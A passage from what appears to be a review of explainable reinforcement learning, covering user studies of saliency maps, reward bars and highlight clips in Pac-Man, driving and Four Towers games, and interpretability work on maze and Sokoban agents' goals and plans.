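| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | No | 2.50 | 70% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | Yes | 2.55 | 71% |

The choice of clips mattered more than the maps. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV significantly improved the object scores with and without maps, and the choices between agents when there were no maps.

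Saliency maps had no statistically significant benefit, though two results came close. With random clips, 54% of choices were correct without the maps and 65% with them (p = 0.062). With HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, the average score for strategy descriptions was 1.50 without the maps and 2.13 with them (p = 0.088). The study made many comparisons, so either result could easily be due to chance.

The written answers suggest that the clips and maps conveyed different things. People who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips were better at naming the agents' goals, such as power pills. Those who saw maps more often noticed that the agents relied on the area around Pac-Man. But fewer than a third of the reasons people gave for their answers mentioned the highlighting. In pilot studies, some people thought an agent was good because its attention was spread widely, when it had not yet learned what was important. Participants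 with training in AI did better with maps when choosing between agents, but each group had only four or five of them.

### The objection to saliency maps

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, argue that people use saliency maps to support causal stories they haven't tested. Among 90 papers, they found 11 that used saliency maps to make claims about agents, with 46 claims in total. All 46 treated the bright areas as the focus of the agent's attention, and 40 also proposed what the agent had learned. Only three had further experimental evidence. Some claims were also too vague to test. For example, one paper reported that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, and it is unclear what experiment could show this to be false.

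Their main example is Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. Skilled players open a tunnel through the wall so that the ball can hit the bricks at the top. One agent's saliency map was bright around such a tunnel, which seems to show that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels.

Atrey and colleagues derived a testable prediction from this explanation. If the agent recognises tunnels, moving the tunnel sideways should move the bright area with it. They moved the bricks using ToyBox, a set of Atari games whose contents an experimenter can edit. This keeps the picture realistic, whereas the blurring or masking used to make many saliency maps can produce images that would never occur in the game.

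The bright pattern did not follow the tunnel to the other side, even when the researchers mirrored the ball, the paddle and the bricks together. The map was therefore poor evidence that the agent had a general idea of a tunnel. The agent may still have learned to aim at a tunnel in one place, since agents can learn one side of a task better than the other, as the Cart Pole agent did. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses, which researchers then need to test by changing the game.

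Later work has answered only part of this objection. Huber and colleagues tested whether their maps depended on what the network had learned by replacing its layers with random numbers one after another, starting at the output. The maps changed, so they reflected the training to some extent. But they depended too little on the last layers, where the network turns what it has detected into a value for each action, so they hardly differed between actions. Such a map can't explain why the agent went left instead of right. The test also can't show whether a person's interpretation of the map is true.

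### Reward bars in place of saliency maps

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* reports two studies that combined HIGHLIGHTS with reward decomposition, which splits each Q-value into named parts. The first used Highway, a simulated multi-lane road, and had 127 participants after the researchers excluded careless answers. The second used Ms. Pac-Man and had 159.

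The researchers trained agents with different priorities. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for keeping to the right-hand lane. Participants compared two kinds of reward at a time and decided which the agent preferred, or whether it was indifferent. They saw eight moments of driving or five of Pac-Man, chosen either by a version of HIGHLIGHTS or at random. Half the groups saw these moments as short videos, and the other half as still images with reward bars.

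Bars significantly improved people's answers in both environments, whichever way the program chose the moments. Without bars, HIGHLIGHTS was better than random choice in Pac-Man but made no significant difference in Highway. With bars, it brought no significant overall gain in either environment.

It may have helped when an agent's preferences were close. The table gives the share of correct answers for the driver described above and for a Pac-Man agent that slightly preferred blue ghosts to ordinary pellets.

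| What participants saw | Driver | Pac-Man agent |
|---|---|---|
| Random moments, no bars | 18% | 12% |
| HIGHLIGHTS moments, no bars | 26% | 30% |
| Random moments with bars | 44% | 20% |
| HIGHLIGHTS moments with bars | 55% | 31% |

The evidence for this is weak. For the driver, the 95% confidence intervals overlap considerably: 41–69% with HIGHLIGHTS and bars, and 34–54% with random moments and bars. For the Pac-Man agent, no group did better than the one in three expected from guessing among three possible answers.

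The studies also favoured the bars in some ways. The researchers acknowledge that bars may have suited the task too well, since they show directly how much of each reward the agent expects. In Pac-Man, participants with bars also saw some of the Q-values used to decide the correct answers. The reward settings alone didn't determine the agents' preferences, because a maze has far more pellets than ghosts. An agent trained on the game's ordinary rewards therefore prioritised pellets, although each one was worth the least. The researchers decided what each agent preferred by watching its Q-values and actions over several games.

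In Pac-Man, participants saw bars only for the action the agent chose, because several of the nine actions are redundant. These bars showed which rewards the agent expected, but not why it preferred that action to another. In Highway, participants saw bars for all five actions and could compare them.

### Can people tell what the agent wants?

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, asked a similar question about whole goals. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, each with a different aim:

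- eat dots
- eat power pills and blue ghosts
- survive
- lose a life as quickly as possible

Each of the 100 participants saw four kinds of explanation and answered four questions about each kind. For every question, they chose the agent's goal from the list and rated their confidence. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Share given confidently | Correct when confident |
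|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from the agent's training | 53.0% | 68% | 57% |
| Text and chart of the rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 45% | 37% |
| Sentence naming the agent's next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% |

The last two columns combine the ratings "confident" and "very confident". People were confident in more than half of their answers about the next action, but these answers were barely better than guesses. Accuracy generally rose with confidence only when people saw the videos. Ratings of how well people understood each explanation were also misleading. On a scale from 1 to 5, the videos scored 3.56 and the sentences 3.50, although the videos led to far more correct answers.

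The video method also chooses a moment to show, but based on its similarity to the current state rather than its importance. It worked best for the agent that ate power pills and ghosts (69.3% correct) and worst for the one that ate dots (40.5%). People often mistook the dot-eating agent for the power-pill agent, probably because both spent much of their time eating. The study had no group without an explanation, so it can't show how much people would have worked out from the game screen alone.

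The reward forecasts were useful mainly for one goal. People recognised the agent whose goal was to lose a life in 50.5% of cases, because it was the only one with forecasts of negative rewards. The other agents' forecasts were all positive, and accuracy for them was close to chance. The forecasts showed the size and timing of rewards but, unlike the bars in the previous studies, did not name them.

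The saliency results support Atrey and colleagues' objection. For all four goals, the most common answer was wrong. For example, many people thought the agent that was trying to lose a life was trying to eat dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that the parts of the screen people consider important for a given goal differ from the parts the network uses, so people consistently draw the wrong conclusion from a saliency map.

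### Mapping crashes and near-crashes

A program can also choose moments without using the agent's Q-values. Gros, Groß and colleagues (2025) did this in *Visual Analysis of Action Policy Behavior*, using a driving grid where a car follows a planned route through streets with other traffic. At each step, the agent can change its speed by at most one unit along each of the grid's two axes, which gives it nine actions. Ice can make the car slide, sand can stop it, and broken road can damage its tyres.

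The other cars keep to the right, move one cell per step and choose at random where to turn. They get in the agent's way but aren't programmed to stop it. Pac-Man's ghosts are more like opponents because they pursue the agent. In Amir and Amir's version, they chase Pac-Man 80% of the time and otherwise move at random. Both the cars and the ghosts follow fixed rules that don't change in response to the agent's policy, so the agent can learn them as part of the environment. Both environments therefore fall between those where the agent acts alone and those where it faces an opponent that makes its own decisions.

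Gros and colleagues call a state critical if a crash will happen within a few steps unless one of the cars involved changes its speed or direction. Suppose the agent is driving in the wrong lane at two cells per step, and a car six cells ahead is coming towards it at one cell per step. The gap closes by three cells per step, so the time to collision is two steps.

The program collects critical states from many runs and draws them on the map. Each position has a symbol with four rings, one for crashes and three for possible crashes one, two or three steps away. A ring's colour shows how many such states occurred there. A user can select a position, list its states and replay each run to see the agent's action, the intended result and the actual result.

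This measure can find dangers that the agent fails to recognise, which HIGHLIGHTS may miss. But it covers only collisions and doesn't show what the agent expected to happen.

The researchers tested the tool with 68 students. Half used the full tool, and half used a version that showed the runs without marking critical states. In the first part, participants had 20 minutes to classify seven situations, for example as an avoidable accident or a lucky escape. The group with the full tool did better on most questions, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

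In the second part, participants had 30 minutes to find an example of each type and explain why it fitted. With the full tool, they found about 15% more correct examples and correctly explained 90% of these, a 22% improvement on the simpler version. These differences were significant. This task required searching many runs, which is much easier when the program has already marked the critical states. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that the tool helps people find dangerous moments than that it helps them judge a situation they are shown.

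## Mazes and Sokoban: reading the policy from inside the network

Video clips and saliency maps don't show what the network computes between the screen and the action, so some researchers look for goals and plans in the network's activations, the numbers its units produce as they process an input. Puzzles in which one agent moves around a grid suit this work well because the networks that play them often store their activations in grids too. Each of these grids is called a channel, and a number near its top right usually corresponds to the top right of the board.

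### Probes and interventions

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a concept from activations. Suppose the concept is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off a certain square, and the network has 32 activations for that square. For each possible answer k, the probe has a list of 32 weights, w_k. It multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results:

score of answer k = w_k · g

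where g is the list of activations. The answer with the highest score is the probe's prediction. Researchers fit the weights to recorded games, in which they know what the agent went on to do, and leave the agent itself unchanged.

An accurate probe doesn't show that the agent uses the concept. The probe may compute the concept itself from a copy of the board in the activations, which researchers can check for by training a second probe on the board alone. The activations may represent the concept without affecting the agent's choice. They may also represent only something correlated with the concept. In a maze where the cheese is always in one corner, a probe for the cheese's position could succeed by reading activations that track only the corner.

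An intervention directly tests whether the network uses the information that an explanation says it uses, and so whether the explanation is faithful. The experimenter changes some activations while the network is running and checks whether the agent's behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. A large change can disrupt a network in many ways, so a good experiment predicts one particular new behaviour and compares the result with the effects of random changes of similar size.

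### Cheese or corner?

The maze experiments began with *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), in which Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent, drawn as a mouse, to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese to random places, the agent still found its way through unfamiliar mazes, but it ignored the cheese and went to the corner. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal its designer did not intend. During training, going to the corner and going to the cheese had earned the same reward, so the agent could not learn from the reward which one was intended.

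More varied training reduces the problem. As Langosco and colleagues widened the region where the cheese could appear during training, the agent did better with cheese placed anywhere, although it kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In CoinRun, a platform game with a coin at the right-hand end of each level, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar result for agents trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level. The maze is still used as a test. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) includes a new version called Cheese in the Corner and credits the original idea to the AI researcher Evan Hubinger.

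Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked inside one of Langosco and colleagues' networks, which had 3.5 million weights and was trained with cheese anywhere in the top right five-by-five region. They ran it in 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 runs in which the cheese was outside that region and the routes to the cheese and to the top right corner separated at a point they call the decision square.

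The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these runs. Many of the others ended near the corner, but in some the agent went to neither place. This agent was much better at finding the cheese than the one in the original demonstration, probably because its training was more varied. Networks trained with cheese only in the top right square, or only in the top right two-by-two region, did not pursue it outside the five-by-five region at all.

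Three distances helped to predict which way the agent would go: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the distance from the decision square to the cheese, measured both in steps and in a straight line. A statistical model using all three was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the maze's layout affects which one it pursues.

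They also suggest that cheese attracts the agent more when it is close in a straight line, even if walls make the route long. The evidence for this is weaker, since removing the straight-line distance from the decision square lowered the model's accuracy only to 81.7%, and in four of the 13 networks they compared, this distance had no effect or the opposite effect.

### Editing the position of the cheese

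About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels of 16 by 16 numbers. Mini and colleagues looked at pictures of these channels and found 11 with high values where the cheese was. When they moved the cheese, the high values moved too.

To test whether these channels affected the agent's choice, the researchers replaced the channels' activations with those from a different maze. If the channels represent only the position of the cheese, this should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, the most probable action at the decision square changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place and in 40% when it was elsewhere. The channels therefore carry the cheese's position and something else that slightly affects the agent.

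The effect is smaller away from the decision square. Averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, the replacement changed the action probabilities by 1.26% when the new cheese position was random and by 0.88% when it was the same. For 11 other channels picked at random, the changes were 0.54% and 0.60%. A small average is expected because most squares in a maze offer little choice of route, but Mini and colleagues acknowledge that the result is weaker than it would be if their account were entirely right.

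They then edited the channels by hand. In channel 55, they set a single activation, out of 32,768 at that stage of the network, to +5.5. The agent often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure the effect, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn and calculated a score from the probabilities p₁ to pₙ of the n moves that lead straight there:

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

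In 13-by-13 mazes, editing channel 55 gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. These scores describe a typical single move, so on a ten-step path, a score of 0.695 means a 0.695¹⁰, or about 2.6%, chance of reaching the target without a wrong or wasted move. An agent that strays may still get there later. Squares far from the route to the top right corner were the hardest targets. Putting real cheese on the target worked better than any edit, so the network must also have ways of tracking cheese outside the 11 channels.

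Another edit used the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting this difference, which the researchers call the cheese vector, made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese in a test of 100 mazes. In several mazes, it had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Adding the vector did not make the agent more likely to go to the cheese. A cheese vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. The vector seems to represent cheese at a particular location rather than a general preference for cheese.

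### Sokoban and the DRC agent

A maze agent can reach its goal by following one path, but in Sokoban an early mistake can make the puzzle unsolvable. The player moves around an eight-by-eight grid and must push four boxes onto four targets. Walking into a box pushes it one square. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a Sokoban agent called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. It is a recurrent network, so it keeps activations from one move to the next as a kind of memory. It has three layers, each with 32 channels, and runs all three layers three times before every move. Each run is called a tick. The agent is model-free, meaning its designers gave it neither a model of the game's rules nor a procedure for searching through future moves.

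Even so, DRC agents behave as if they plan. They solve more levels when they have to wait a few steps before their first move, which gives the network more ticks. Something other than planning might produce this behaviour, so Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. An earlier study had found evidence of look-ahead in a chess network, but had not tested for planning in this wider sense.

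### Drawing the plan square by square

Bush and colleagues probed for two concepts on every square. One is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the other is the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The correct values depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could only fill them in after the game.

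The correct answer for most squares is "never", so a probe that always gave that answer would look accurate. The researchers therefore used F1 scores, which combine how often the probe is right when it gives an answer with the share of true cases it finds, and which have a maximum of 1. The table shows the average score over the five answers, given as a range where the network's three layers differed.

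| What the probe reads | Agent's movement | Box pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Activations for one square | 0.80–0.86 | 0.87–0.93 |
| Activations for a 3×3 patch | 0.88–0.90 | 0.94–0.95 |
| The board, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| The board, a 3×3 patch | 0.46 | 0.52 |

A single square of the board contains no information about boxes elsewhere, so the board probes predictably did badly. A probe on one square's activations is just as simple, so its success means that the network had already combined information from across the board and stored the result at that square.

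Each prediction belongs to a square, so the researchers could draw them all as arrows on the board. The arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, often before the agent had moved. Anyone can compare the drawing with the route the agent then takes. The drawing also shows mistakes, such as a missing arrow in an otherwise complete path. The plans for boxes had fewer mistakes than those for the agent's own movements, and the agent nearly always corrected its mistakes later.

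The drawings changed from tick to tick. Paths grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at once, and the agent sometimes dropped a short route that would have blocked a corridor. In the examples shown, the agent found another route when the researchers added a wall across its planned one. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the agent switched to it in three of the five examples and kept to the old route in the other two. These are selected cases and don't show how often the agent revises a plan.

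A more systematic test used levels with a box and a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another pair at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target blocks the corridor. If the agent searches backwards from the far end, it should need more time when the corridor is longer. To solve at least half the levels, the agent needed no waiting steps when the corridor was two squares long and three when it was 14 squares long.

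### Forcing the longer route

To test whether the agent acts on these plans, Bush and colleagues added a probe's weights to the activations for a square:

new g = g + w_k

This raises the probe's score for answer k at that square. If the agent uses the same information, its plan should change too.

The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, and the agent normally took the short one. They added the weights for "never" to the squares of the short route, and the weights for the direction that led along the long route to the squares at its start. An intervention counted as successful only if the agent took the long route and still solved the level. They made 25 levels of each type and used rotations and reflections to turn them into 200.

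| Intervention | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random weights | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random weights | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random weights succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied widely between sets. With only two routes, almost any disturbance on the short one may send the agent along the other. The strongest evidence on box plans therefore comes from the third layer, where random weights almost never worked.

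Another experiment's results are harder to explain as an effect of just disturbing the network. In 200 levels with a corridor that the agent could block, it solved none unless it had time to wait. Adding the weights for stepping into the corridor, or for pushing the first box out of the way, let it solve levels without waiting, although the effect depended on which layer the researchers changed.

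### How the network builds a plan

A probe can locate a plan without showing how the network made it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced much of that process in another agent of the same DRC design. They could read the plan without a probe because individual channels stood for directions. If the "right" channel for boxes has a high value at a square, the agent is likely to push a box right from there. The researchers call these path channels and counted 59 among the network's 96 channels.

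The network updates each channel with kernels, small grids of weights that calculate a square's new value from the values around it. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the kernels build a plan as follows:

1. **Start.** They place high values next to the boxes, the targets and the agent.
2. **Extend.** They lengthen each path by one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a path usually turns only when it can't continue.
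3. **Retreat.** Walls produce negative values. These spread back along a path that has hit a wall and weaken it, which lets another path take over.
4. **Choose.** Where two directions compete at the same square, each reduces the other until only the stronger is left.

Some channels hold moves for roughly the next ten steps, and others hold later ones. The network needs both when it has to push two boxes through the same square in different directions. The later push stays in a long-term channel until the first is complete. Bush and colleagues' arrows can't show both pushes at once, because each arrow records only the next push from its square.

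Taufeeque and colleagues tested several parts of this account. When they erased what the path channels had stored from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 randomly chosen path channels. To test the retreat step, they made the negative values next to a weakening path positive. This stopped the path from weakening in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels, but only 48.9% for short-term ones, where negative values also have other uses.

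Taufeeque and colleagues also compared their channels with probes by using each to try to make the agent take a different action. Editing the box channels worked in 86.3% of cases, and using a box probe in 82.5%. For the agent's movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. They conclude that probes find a predictive representation rather than a causal one, because probes also give weight to channels that are only correlated with the plan. Their results support this for the agent's movements, but for boxes the difference is within the margin of error.

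### A preference that is not a value gap

The values in the path channels are a little like Q-values in that they compete and the highest one wins, but they aren't lower for longer routes. Correct Q-values would be, because Sokoban's reward deducts 0.1 for every step. The agent normally takes the shorter route because that path is the first to connect a box to a target.

Taufeeque and colleagues confirmed this by giving the network two partly finished paths, one 13 squares long and the other seven, each with two squares left to fill in. The agent chose the longer path, although its six extra pushes reduced the reward by 0.6. When they left three squares to fill in on the long path and two on the short one, the agent chose the short one. An explanation that the agent prefers the shorter route because it loses less reward would predict its usual behaviour correctly but give the wrong reason.

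The researchers call the agent a mesa-optimiser, a term Hubinger and others introduced for a trained system that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning. As in the maze, the network's goal differs from what its designers rewarded, though here the difference is usually harmless.

### What is still unexplained

Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 of the 96 channels. They also don't explain how the agent decides when to leave one box and work on another, which it sometimes does to save steps. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can also make it choose a different plan for no apparent reason. In the maze network, Mini and colleagues found channels for the cheese but did not identify a matching set for the corner, so the corner goal, which made the network interesting, is less well understood.

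It is also unclear how far the Sokoban results extend. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar channels and kernels in four more DRC networks, so the first was not a fluke of training. But a DRC keeps its activations aligned with the board, and Sokoban has obvious places to start a search from either end, which may not be true of other networks and tasks. Bush and colleagues report some evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent with a different design and in a DRC agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man. Neither group tested whether the drawn plans help people predict what an agent will do.

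## A four-quadrant strategy game: what 124 non-experts understood

Anderson and colleagues showed one agent's decisions to 124 people with no training in AI, then measured how well they could predict the agent and how well they could describe it. The experiment tested whether people could use reward bars and saliency maps, which are more common displays than the network readings in the Sokoban studies. Neither Sokoban study tested whether people could use those readings. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) reports the same experiment at greater length and adds results on mental effort and on how people made their predictions.

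### A war without a second player

In the game, which later papers call Four Towers, the agent controls a tank in the middle of a map with four quadrants. At each decision point, it must attack an object in one of the quadrants. Black objects are enemies and white objects are allies. The objects include large and small forts, cities, towns and enemy tanks.

The agent gains points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses points when its own tank or an ally is damaged. After destroying its target, it moves to a new map with its remaining health, and the game ends when its health runs out. Attacking a large fort can earn more points than attacking a small one, but a large fort also does more damage, so the tank may be able to make fewer attacks afterward.

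Neither version of the paper describes a second player who chooses moves or pursues a score. According to the scoring guide in the journal version, enemy forts do nothing in the quadrants the agent doesn't attack. Enemy tanks can attack allies, but the rules don't describe any way for them to adapt to the agent's policy. In this respect, the tanks are more like Pac-Man's ghosts than an opposing player.

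### Bars for attacks, maps for objects

The agent used decomposed SARSA, one of the methods tested in Cliffworld, to learn its Q-values in six parts. Three parts covered damage to enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities, and the other three covered their destruction. With one bar per part for each of the four possible attacks, there were 24 reward bars.

In *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues, 2024), the total Q-values at the first decision point were 31, −28, −284 and −313. The map had two enemies and two allies, so the first two values are probably for attacking enemies and the last two for attacking allies. The two best attacks differed by only 59 points.

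The saliency maps showed which objects affected these values. There were five kinds, for health, tanks, size, side (friend or enemy), and whether an object was a city or a fort. The program made each map by perturbation, changing one property of one object at a time and measuring how far the value of one reward part moved:

   Δ = |Q_c(changed state, a) − Q_c(original state, a)|

For health, it tried values 30% above and below the current one and kept the larger difference. It divided the result by the largest difference of that kind found in 16,855 games and coloured the whole object on a scale from black to white.

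Changing whole objects keeps the altered state realistic, as it did in the Breakout tests with ToyBox. But the absolute value hides whether the change made the attack look better or worse. Because of the scaling, equally bright objects on different maps can also represent very different numbers of points. For example, if changes in health moved a value by at most 10 points and changes of side moved it by up to 100, the same colour could mean 8 points on the health map and 80 on the side map.

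### Four groups and a scored description

The participants were students at Oregon State University. The researchers excluded computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course, but 97 of the 124 had played real-time strategy games for at least ten hours. Each of the four groups had 30 to 32 people. One group saw saliency maps, one saw reward bars, one saw both, and one saw neither.

After a 20-minute tutorial, all participants went through the same 14 decision points from four games. At each one, they saw the map, clicked on the object they expected the agent to attack, and gave a reason. They then saw the agent's choice and their group's explanation of it, so an explanation could help only with later predictions.

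At the end, participants described in their own words how the agent made decisions. The researchers scored these descriptions to measure each person's mental model. The table lists some of the points they looked for.

| What the description included | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| The agent acts consistently | +25 |
| It tries to maximise its score | +25 |
| It attacks enemies rather than allies | +25 |
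| It prefers large targets | +12.5 |
| It prefers healthy targets | +12.5 |
| It does little to protect allies, or declines to attack an enemy tank | +10 |
| It expects too many penalties if it stays alive | +10 |
| It considers future rewards | +5 |
| It tries to preserve its own tank (false) | −15 |

Two researchers separately scored a fifth of the answers and agreed on 90.2% of their decisions. One of them then scored the rest. Changing the size of the smaller bonuses and deductions made little difference to the comparison between groups.

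### Better descriptions, especially with bars

People who saw both displays wrote significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither. The published test results imply an average difference of about 23 points, which is nearly the value of one of the main concepts.

| Comparison of description scores | p-value |
|---|---|
| Both displays against neither | 0.005 |
| Everyone with bars against everyone without | 0.0123 |
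| Everyone with saliency maps against everyone without | 0.0858 |

Anderson and colleagues call the saliency result marginal because it misses the usual 0.05 threshold. They also conclude that only the two displays together produced a significant improvement over having neither. Two modest, separate benefits could add up to the same results, so this doesn't show that the displays strengthen each other's effects.

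The scoring may also have favoured participants who saw the bars. The tutorial introduced the bars as the agent's prediction of its future score, and participants earned 25 points for saying that the agent tried to maximise its score. Of the 46 people who said so, 36 had seen bars, which alone would raise that group's average by about ten points. They may have understood the agent better or just repeated the tutorial's explanation of the bars.

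Saliency maps also seemed to help people notice that when the tank was close to death, the agent often made a final attack without regard to its survival. Ten of the 15 people who described this had seen maps. The evidence is weak, because half of all participants saw maps, so seven or eight of the 15 would be expected by chance. The researchers also picked this observation out of 18 kinds because it differed between groups.

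### Why the agent expected to hit its friends

The trained agent appeared never to attack an ally if it had another option. Yet its bars often showed a large expected loss from damage to allies, even for attacks on enemies. Anderson and colleagues call this paranoia and treat it as a bug in the agent's estimates.

They traced it to SARSA's on-policy learning, which includes exploratory moves in its estimates, as in Cliffworld. At the end of training, this agent still attacked at random 10% of the time, and some of those attacks hit allies. Its bars therefore still included an expected loss from accidents that could no longer happen.

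An example with invented penalties shows how the error grows. Suppose every map has two allies and attacking one loses 300 points. An agent that picks a quadrant at random one time in ten will attack an ally in 5% of its decisions, losing an average of 15 points per decision. With the agent's discount factor of 0.9, one more decision after the current attack adds an expected loss of 13.5 points, and four more add a total of about 46. The agent therefore undervalues staying alive and overvalues attacks that leave the tank badly damaged.

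The figures for the first decision point fit this account. The agent earned 121 points by attacking, but the attack's Q-value was only 31. If the Q-value correctly included those points, it also included a later loss of about 90 discounted points.

In Cliffworld, Juozapaitis and colleagues found almost no error of this kind in their SARSA agent. The problem may have been worse here because an ally was often one random choice away, whereas many cells in Cliffworld are far from a cliff.

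Only eight participants noticed the agent's exaggerated fear, and all eight had seen bars. If bars made no difference, the chance that all eight would come from the groups with bars is about 0.3%. The bars made the fault visible because they accurately showed the agent's wrong estimate of the future. But 54 other people saw the same bars and didn't mention the fault. One of the eight, the highest-scoring participant, wrote that the agent attacked the largest base so that the base would take the most damage and be less able to harm the agent's allies later.

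### Fourteen predictions

The displays did not clearly improve prediction. Accuracy varied widely between decision points, each group was the most accurate at several of them, and no group got better over time. Everyone saw the same decisions in the same order, so if the later ones were harder, that could have hidden some learning.

| Decision points | Situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5, 13 | The choice was fairly obvious | At least 75% were right with neither display |
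| 4, 7 | The agent ignored an enemy tank that threatened an ally | Few were right, but the groups with bars did best |
| 6, 9, 11 | Some participants with both displays tried to weigh everything they had seen | Worst with both displays, best with neither |
| 10, 12 | The agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies | No group did better than the 25% expected from guessing |

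At the fourth decision point, most people expected the agent to attack the enemy tank, either because it was weak or because it threatened an ally. Only 19 people predicted the correct target, and 13 of them had seen bars. The agent attacked tanks only when there was no other enemy. None of its six reward parts was for damaging a tank, so anyone who studied the bars could have worked out that it gained more from attacking forts.

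At the tenth decision point, everyone who saw only bars was wrong. Anderson and colleagues suggested that these people needed the saliency maps to see how much the tank's own health mattered. In the conference paper they called the tank's health the key to the decision, but in the journal version they said only that it might have been. Even people who saw both displays did no better at this point than if they had guessed.

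### More information, more effort

At decision points 6, 9 and 11, some people who saw both displays tried to combine several factors and chose the wrong target. At point 6, one person who saw neither display got the right answer by picking the enemy with the lowest health. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the two displays together gave people too much to process. The accuracy figures alone are weak evidence for this, because with four groups and 14 decision points, each group would come last three or four times on average by chance.

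The time people took is better evidence. They had 12 minutes for the first decision and eight for each of the others. The group with both displays ran out of time 17 times, compared with ten for the other three groups combined. In the conference paper, the researchers added the extra time people spent with bars alone to the extra time spent with maps alone. The extra time spent with both displays was greater than this sum at every decision point.

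According to the journal version, people who saw only saliency maps had one row of them, for the action the agent chose, while people with both displays had four rows. The additional time may therefore have come from the extra maps rather than from the effort of combining maps with bars. The same difference affects the main result, because the group with the best descriptions also had more detailed saliency maps. The researchers had no eye-tracking data to show how many maps people looked at.

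Participants also rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire. Those who saw bars, with or without maps, reported significantly higher mental demand than those who saw only maps (p = 0.007). People who saw both also felt more pressed for time than the separate ratings for bars and maps would predict (p = 0.015). The number of maps could have contributed to this result too. The predicted rating came from the averages of three other groups, but the test seems to treat it as exact, so the real uncertainty is greater.

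### Why better descriptions did not bring better predictions

Participants could earn full marks for describing the agent's general rules without being able to apply them. Knowing that the agent prefers large, healthy enemies isn't enough to predict which of three similar forts it will attack. The choice can depend on a small difference in value, which participants had to judge before they saw the bars for the new map.

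Anderson and colleagues read the reasons participants gave for their predictions and counted how often, over the 14 decisions, each person used the current state of the game or imagined what the next explanation would show.

| Group | Used the current game state | Imagined the next explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Neither display | 11.6 | Not applicable |
| Saliency maps | 11.2 | 1.0 |
| Reward bars | 9.1 | 3.5 |
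| Both | 10.4 | 3.3 |

People who had seen bars often imagined which attack would have the tallest ones. This is sensible because the agent chooses by the total of its bars, but it requires estimating numbers that depend on the whole map. The group with only bars mentioned the current state significantly less than the others. The researchers suggest that these participants may have spent too much time looking at the bars, which were in a different part of the screen from the map. In the group with both displays, 91% of the imagined explanations involved only bars, so people rarely used the maps for this.

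The way of scoring predictions could also have hidden a benefit. A person who chose the agent's second-best target got no points, the same as a person who chose the worst. Koujalgi and colleagues therefore reanalysed the data with partial credit, using the value gap between the agent's choice and the participant's prediction:

loss in value = Q(agent's choice) − Q(predicted choice)

At the first decision point, predicting the second-best attack gives a loss of 31 − (−28) = 59, and predicting the worst gives 31 − (−313) = 344. The researchers also tried a simpler measure based on rank, in which these two mistakes count as 1 and 3. The four groups did not differ significantly on either measure (p = 0.8741 for value and p = 0.5947 for rank).

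This makes it less likely that all-or-nothing scoring hid a large benefit. But partial credit can't help much when nearly everyone gives the same answer, whether because the choice is obvious or because people share a mistaken idea of the agent. The loss in value also depends on the agent's own estimates, including those that are too pessimistic about hitting allies.

### How far the results extend

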